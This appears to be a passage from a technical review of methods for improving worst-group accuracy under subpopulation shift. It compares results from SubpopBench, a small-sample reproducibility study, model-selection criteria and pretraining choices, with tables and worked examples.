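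The losses are small on CheXpert and Citybirds, but on MetaShift the rule selects LISA, which scores 7.7 points below resampling. Averaged over the eight datasets, choosing the closest benchmark gives 71.8%, always using resampling gives 72.3%, and always using GroupDRO gives 71.5%. Without MetaShift, the closest-benchmark rule would lead resampling by about half a point. These differences are too small to show which rule is better with only eight datasets, and Bell and colleagues say only that choosing by the closest benchmark may improve performance.

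The advice to leave out invalid benchmarks before averaging has somewhat more support. Resampling beats GroupDRO on six of the eight datasets and loses on CelebA and Citybirds, but most of its average advantage comes from MetaShift. On a ninth dataset, CivilComments, the two methods practically tie (72.53% for GroupDRO and 72.50% for resampling).

Bell and colleagues also identify four methods that typically have high worst-group accuracy and vary little between benchmarks: CRT, reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO. A developer with group labels may find a shortlist like this more useful than a prediction of the single best method. Calculating K already requires group labels and two trained models, and the developer could use the same labels to compare the four methods directly on the new dataset.

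## How group labels, tuning, metrics and pretraining change the comparison

Besides the type of shift, a method's rank depends on whether group labels exist, which metric is used to select the final model, which metric is used to rank it, and which pretrained network it starts from.

### What methods lose without group labels

Yang and colleagues compare methods when group labels are available in both the training and validation data, only in the validation data, and in neither. Group labels in the validation data are enough to select a model by worst-group accuracy. Without any group labels, each class has to serve as a group. GroupDRO and group reweighting can then correct only for differences between classes, LISA becomes identical to Mixup, and worst-class accuracy replaces worst-group accuracy for model selection.

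The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) without any group labels and with labels in both training and validation.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 → 69.1 | 57.6 → 62.6 | 63.2 → 63.7 | 66.4 → 66.8 | 82.1 → 82.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 → 72.0 | 48.3 → 70.0 | 51.0 → 64.3 | 65.1 → 69.1 | 82.6 → 83.6 |
| GroupDRO | 73.1 → 78.6 | 68.3 → 89.0 | 61.5 → 70.6 | 64.1 → 76.0 | 83.1 → 85.6 |
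| Reweighting | 71.9 → 86.9 | 69.6 → 89.7 | 59.3 → 72.5 | 64.2 → 68.8 | 83.1 → 85.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.0 → 91.0 | 73.7 → 90.4 | 64.4 → 69.6 | 63.8 → 68.5 | 81.4 → 85.4 |

ERM ignores group labels during training, so it gains only from better model selection, by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 9.9 for GroupDRO and 11.1 for reweighting. Just Train Twice (JTT) also trains without group labels, yet it gains 8.2 points on average. JTT requires choosing when to stop training its first model and how much extra weight to give that model's errors, and worst-class accuracy appears to be a poor criterion for both choices. On CelebA, JTT without group labels does worse than ERM.

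The gains are somewhat inflated, because the results with labels come from models selected by their worst-group accuracy on the test set. Yang and colleagues use this oracle selection to estimate the best that each method can do. ImageNetBG has no attribute labels under any condition, so ERM's rise there from 76.8% to 81.0% probably comes from selecting on the test set.

Group labels change the ranking of the methods less than switching datasets does. Across the 17 methods with results both with and without labels, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.78 on CelebA and 0.61 on Waterbirds. For the same methods without labels, the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA scores is only 0.23 (0.27 if LISA and Mixup count as one method).

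### Selecting a model by its worst class

Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute for group labels in model selection. They recorded validation scores throughout training and measured how much test worst-group accuracy a developer would lose by stopping at the best value of each score, compared with an oracle that stops at the best possible point. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for six representative datasets and for all 12.

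| Stopping rule | Six datasets | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Highest AUROC | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 |

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

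Worst-class accuracy is the best of these rules, but most of its advantage comes from datasets with unequal class sizes. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, MIMICNotes, CheXpert and CXRMultisite, it beats overall accuracy by an average of 13.7 points. On the other six, whose classes are closer in size, the average advantage is 1.9 points. Four of the six representative datasets have very unequal class sizes, which helps explain the large contrast between 1.8 and 15.0.

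The accuracy of a class y is an average over its groups:

A_y = Σ_a s(a|y) · A(a, y)

The accuracy on class y, A_y, is the average of its group accuracies A(a, y), each weighted by s(a|y), the share of attribute a among the validation examples of class y. Class imbalance lowers accuracy on every group in the rare class, so that class's A_y falls along with worst-group accuracy and is a good stand-in for it.

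Under spurious correlation, a model does badly on one group in each class, and that group lowers A_y only in proportion to its share of the class. If half of each class has the unusual background, as in the Waterbirds validation set, a rule that uses only the background has a worst-class accuracy of 50%, while a better model that is right 90% of the time in every group has 90%. If only 5% of each class has the unusual background, the rule scores 95%, so worst-class selection would choose it over the better model. The results fit this account. Worst-class selection loses 0.8 points on Waterbirds, but 5.0 on CelebA, where few blond people are men, and 6.9 on CXRMultisite, where most pneumonia patients come from one hospital.

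Pure attribute imbalance has the same problem because an attribute that is rare in every class has little effect on any class average. The losses on MIMIC-CXR (0.9 points) and MultiNLI (1.9 points) are small, but most methods score within a few points of one another on these datasets, so a bad choice lowers the score less.

Under attribute generalization, no validation score can reveal a failure on groups missing from the validation data. SubpopBench treats the classes in ImageNetBG and Living17 as the groups, so worst-class and worst-group accuracy are the same on these datasets, and their losses (0.7 and 1.6) don't contradict this point. Worst-class selection is therefore a sound choice for class imbalance, but for spurious correlation it needs validation data with many examples that go against the correlation.

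### When the validation set has two examples of a group

Many developers have no such validation data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods under these conditions. Four of its image datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, split equally between two classes. Each has a symmetric version, in which 98% of one class has one attribute value and 98% of the other class has the opposite value, and an asymmetric version, in which only one class is skewed. Each rare group has eight training images and two validation images. A fifth dataset, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, keeps its natural proportions, bringing the total to nine test cases.

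The other tasks are judging the brightness of a square, recognizing smiles in portraits with a misleading watermark, recognizing blond hair, and detecting tumours in tissue from two hospitals. Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, from random weights with ERM, then applied each method to the trained network.

Two of the methods are deep feature reweighting and GroupDRO, here used to continue the training of the whole network. The other three work as follows:

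- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal features that represents the misleading attribute, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** penalizes the network for being sensitive to that direction.
- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** generates altered images that change the network's answer. A teacher checks whether the true class has changed, and if it has not, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

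The table shows averages over the nine cases, using true group labels for every method that needs them.

| Method | Average of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| GroupDRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which has the highest average in SubpopBench without group labels, is the weakest correction here. In eight of the nine cases it had only 32 images for retraining, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from. On the follicle dataset, DFR had 372 images and raised the average of the group accuracies from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD.

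CFKD had more outside information than its competitors. A classifier trained on balanced data replaced the human teacher and judged four altered images for every original, or about 4,000 for a set of 1,000. These judgments are a different resource from group labels for 1,000 images, though providing them might be a reasonable use of an expert's time. Bender also led the development of CFKD. The method did not succeed on every dataset, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% on the asymmetric tumour dataset.

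The study's most important result for benchmarking concerns tuning. When a group has two validation images, each image changes the group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5. A model with a true accuracy of 20% on the rare group has a 4% chance of classifying both images correctly. If a developer tried 100 such models and their errors were independent, about four would score 100% on this group's validation images.

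This made the methods with many hyperparameters hard to tune. On the asymmetric version of the blond-hair task, applying P-ClArC at the first layer gave the best validation score, but applying it at the sixth gave the best test result. On the follicle dataset, the P-ClArC model that Delzer and Bender selected scored 76.6%. Another, which differed only in how it calculated the direction to remove, would have scored 81.1%. DFR and GroupDRO had fewer settings to search, and so fewer chances to select a model that scored well on validation by luck.

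Selecting models by worst-class accuracy would not have helped. In the symmetric datasets, a network can misclassify every rare validation image and still reach 98% accuracy on both classes. The uncorrected network for the brightness task reached 97.5% accuracy on its validation set but 1.8% on the worst group of the test set.

Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, which clusters maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. It gave usable labels in only five of the nine cases, and clustering usually worked only when a person drew the cluster boundaries by hand. In the smile dataset, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one rare group, and only 20% of them belonged there.

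### Higher worst-group accuracy at the cost of precision

A model's precision on a class is the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-class precision is the lowest of these values. Yang and colleagues found that worst-class precision tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises, which they call a fundamental tradeoff.

As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 portraits show 100 blond men, 1,200 blond women and 8,700 people who are not blond, and that the model is equally accurate for men and women who are not blond.

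| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men classified as blond | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Blond women classified as blond | 1,110 of 1,200 | 1,140 of 1,200 |
| Other people classified as blond | 360 of 8,700 | 770 of 8,700 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Precision for "blond" | 1,170/1,530 = 76.5% | 1,230/2,000 = 61.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.1% | 91.6% |

Model B correctly identifies 60 more blond people but also mislabels 410 more people as blond. Worst-group accuracy rises by 30 points because there are so few blond men, and precision falls because so many people in the data are not blond. These numbers are close to the SubpopBench results on CelebA with group labels, where ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% and a worst-class precision of 76.4%, and GroupDRO has 89.0% and 61.5%.

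The tradeoff depends on the dataset, however, so "fundamental" is too strong a word. GroupDRO lowers worst-class precision by 14.9 points on CelebA and 8.2 on CivilComments, which both have a rare class, but by only 1.3 on MultiNLI and 0.6 on MetaShift, where the classes are about equal in size. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO raises it by 10.2 points and DFR by 16.8.

AUROC helps explain the difference because it does not depend on the threshold for predicting the positive class. On CelebA, AUROC is 98.4% for ERM and 98.1% for GroupDRO. GroupDRO is therefore no better overall at distinguishing blond people from others, and much of its effect is to predict "blond" at a lower threshold. On Waterbirds, AUROC rises from 91.0% for ERM to 95.5% for GroupDRO and 97.4% for DFR. A network that relies on the background tends to misclassify both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so relying on it less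 reduces both kinds of error. A benchmark that reports only worst-group accuracy cannot show whether a method separates the classes better or predicts the positive class more often.

### The lowest of many scores

Worst-group accuracy becomes harder to use as the number of groups grows. The texture dataset in *Stylized Meta-Album* has 24 validation images per group. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on every group, sampling error alone would put the lowest measured accuracy at about 72% with four groups, 66% with 16 and 59% with 144.

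On hard datasets, the lower score can reach zero, which makes tuning difficult, whereas an equal drop for all models would do no harm. If a model has a true accuracy of 10% on each of ten hard groups, and each group has 24 images, the chance that it gets every image in a given group wrong is 0.9^24, or 8%. If the groups are independent, the chance that this happens in at least one of them is about 57%. More than half of all tuning runs would then have a worst-group accuracy of zero, leaving little information for a search procedure that uses earlier results to choose new settings.

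*Stylized Meta-Album* proposes selecting models by the average accuracy of the M worst groups:

(1/M) · (A_(1) + A_(2) + … + A_(M))

where A_(1) is the lowest group accuracy, A_(2) the next lowest, and so on. In the example, with M = 3, this score is zero only if at least three groups score zero, which has a probability of about 4%.

The researchers tested selecting by the three worst groups (M = 3) on the texture dataset with SUBG, which discards training images until all groups are the same size. They drew ten subsets of the data for each value of K, the number of classes and also of styles, and trained with five random seeds on each subset. The final measure was still worst-group accuracy on the test set. Selecting by the three worst groups gave better results than selecting by the single worst group when K was at least 4 (16 or more groups).

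At K = 8, selecting by overall accuracy was slightly better than selecting by worst-group accuracy. Overall accuracy was among the worst selection criteria in SubpopBench, but the validation sets differ. Those in *Stylized Meta-Album* have the same number of examples in every group, so overall accuracy weights the groups equally. Averaging over three groups would not solve the problem in Delzer and Bender's datasets, which have only four groups, one or two of which have just two validation images.

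### Larger pretraining sets

Most SubpopBench results for images come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with other networks and pretraining data. The table shows worst-group accuracy without group labels for ViT-B, a vision transformer, after supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K (14 million images) or SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram pictures with hashtags as labels).

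| Pretraining data | Waterbirds: ERM | JTT | DFR | CheXpert: ERM | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 49.4% | 52.6% | 81.2% | 40.4% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet-21K | 69.9% | 73.8% | 88.9% | 47.5% | 69.7% | 71.3% |
| SWAG | 82.7% | 81.2% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 63.8% | 71.3% |

On Waterbirds, larger pretraining sets raise ERM's score by 33.3 points and shrink DFR's lead over it from 31.8 points to 5.9. On CheXpert, DFR still leads by 18.8 points with the largest set. Based on the odds formula, this may be because better features can identify a bird so clearly that the background hardly matters, whereas the evidence in an X-ray may remain ambiguous enough for skewed class proportions to bias the answer. Another possible reason is that Instagram pictures are less useful for learning to read X-rays.

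Factors other than the amount of pretraining data also matter. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of CLIP's image encoder, one pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs and the other on 2.3 billion. With ERM, they scored 26.5% and 45.2% on Waterbirds, both below the ViT-B pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

The broad order of DFR, JTT and ERM found with ResNet-50 is fairly stable across other networks on two of the datasets, Waterbirds and CheXpert. Across 11 combinations of architecture and pretraining, DFR is always best on both, and on CheXpert JTT is always second and ERM third. On NICO++, DFR is the sole winner only once, though the tiny test groups make that comparison unreliable.

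Method rankings are less stable on text. On CivilComments without group labels, DFR comes last of the three methods with BERT (62.4%, against 65.6% for ERM and 69.6% for JTT), but first with each of the four other language models. Its lead with RoBERTa is only 0.6 points. RoBERTa was pretrained on far more text than BERT, but ERM scores lower with it (61.0%).

Small differences in these results mean little, because repeating the experiment could change a ranking based on gaps of a few points. ERM with the standard ResNet-50 scores 59.2% on CheXpert in the architecture comparison but 41.7% in the main SubpopBench results. JTT with BERT scores 69.6% on CivilComments in the architecture comparison and 51.0% in the main results.

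### Models that need no training set for the task

Vision-language models such as CLIP and Qwen3-VL can classify pictures from a written prompt, without training on the benchmark. The four types of shift do not describe these models well, because each type compares a test set with a training set of known proportions, and nobody knows how many pictures of waterbirds on land were in the models' pretraining data. Jeon and colleagues included such models in their study of concurrent shifts, but removing groups from the training set cannot change the score, on a fixed test set, of a prompted model that was not trained on that training set.

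A prompted model's rank can change even if its own score does not. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments on Waterbirds, Qwen3-VL had a lower worst-group accuracy than a ResNet-50 trained on the full training set, but a far higher one than the same network trained without the mismatched images. CLIP did much worse than Qwen3-VL, so avoiding a skewed training set is not enough to make a model robust.
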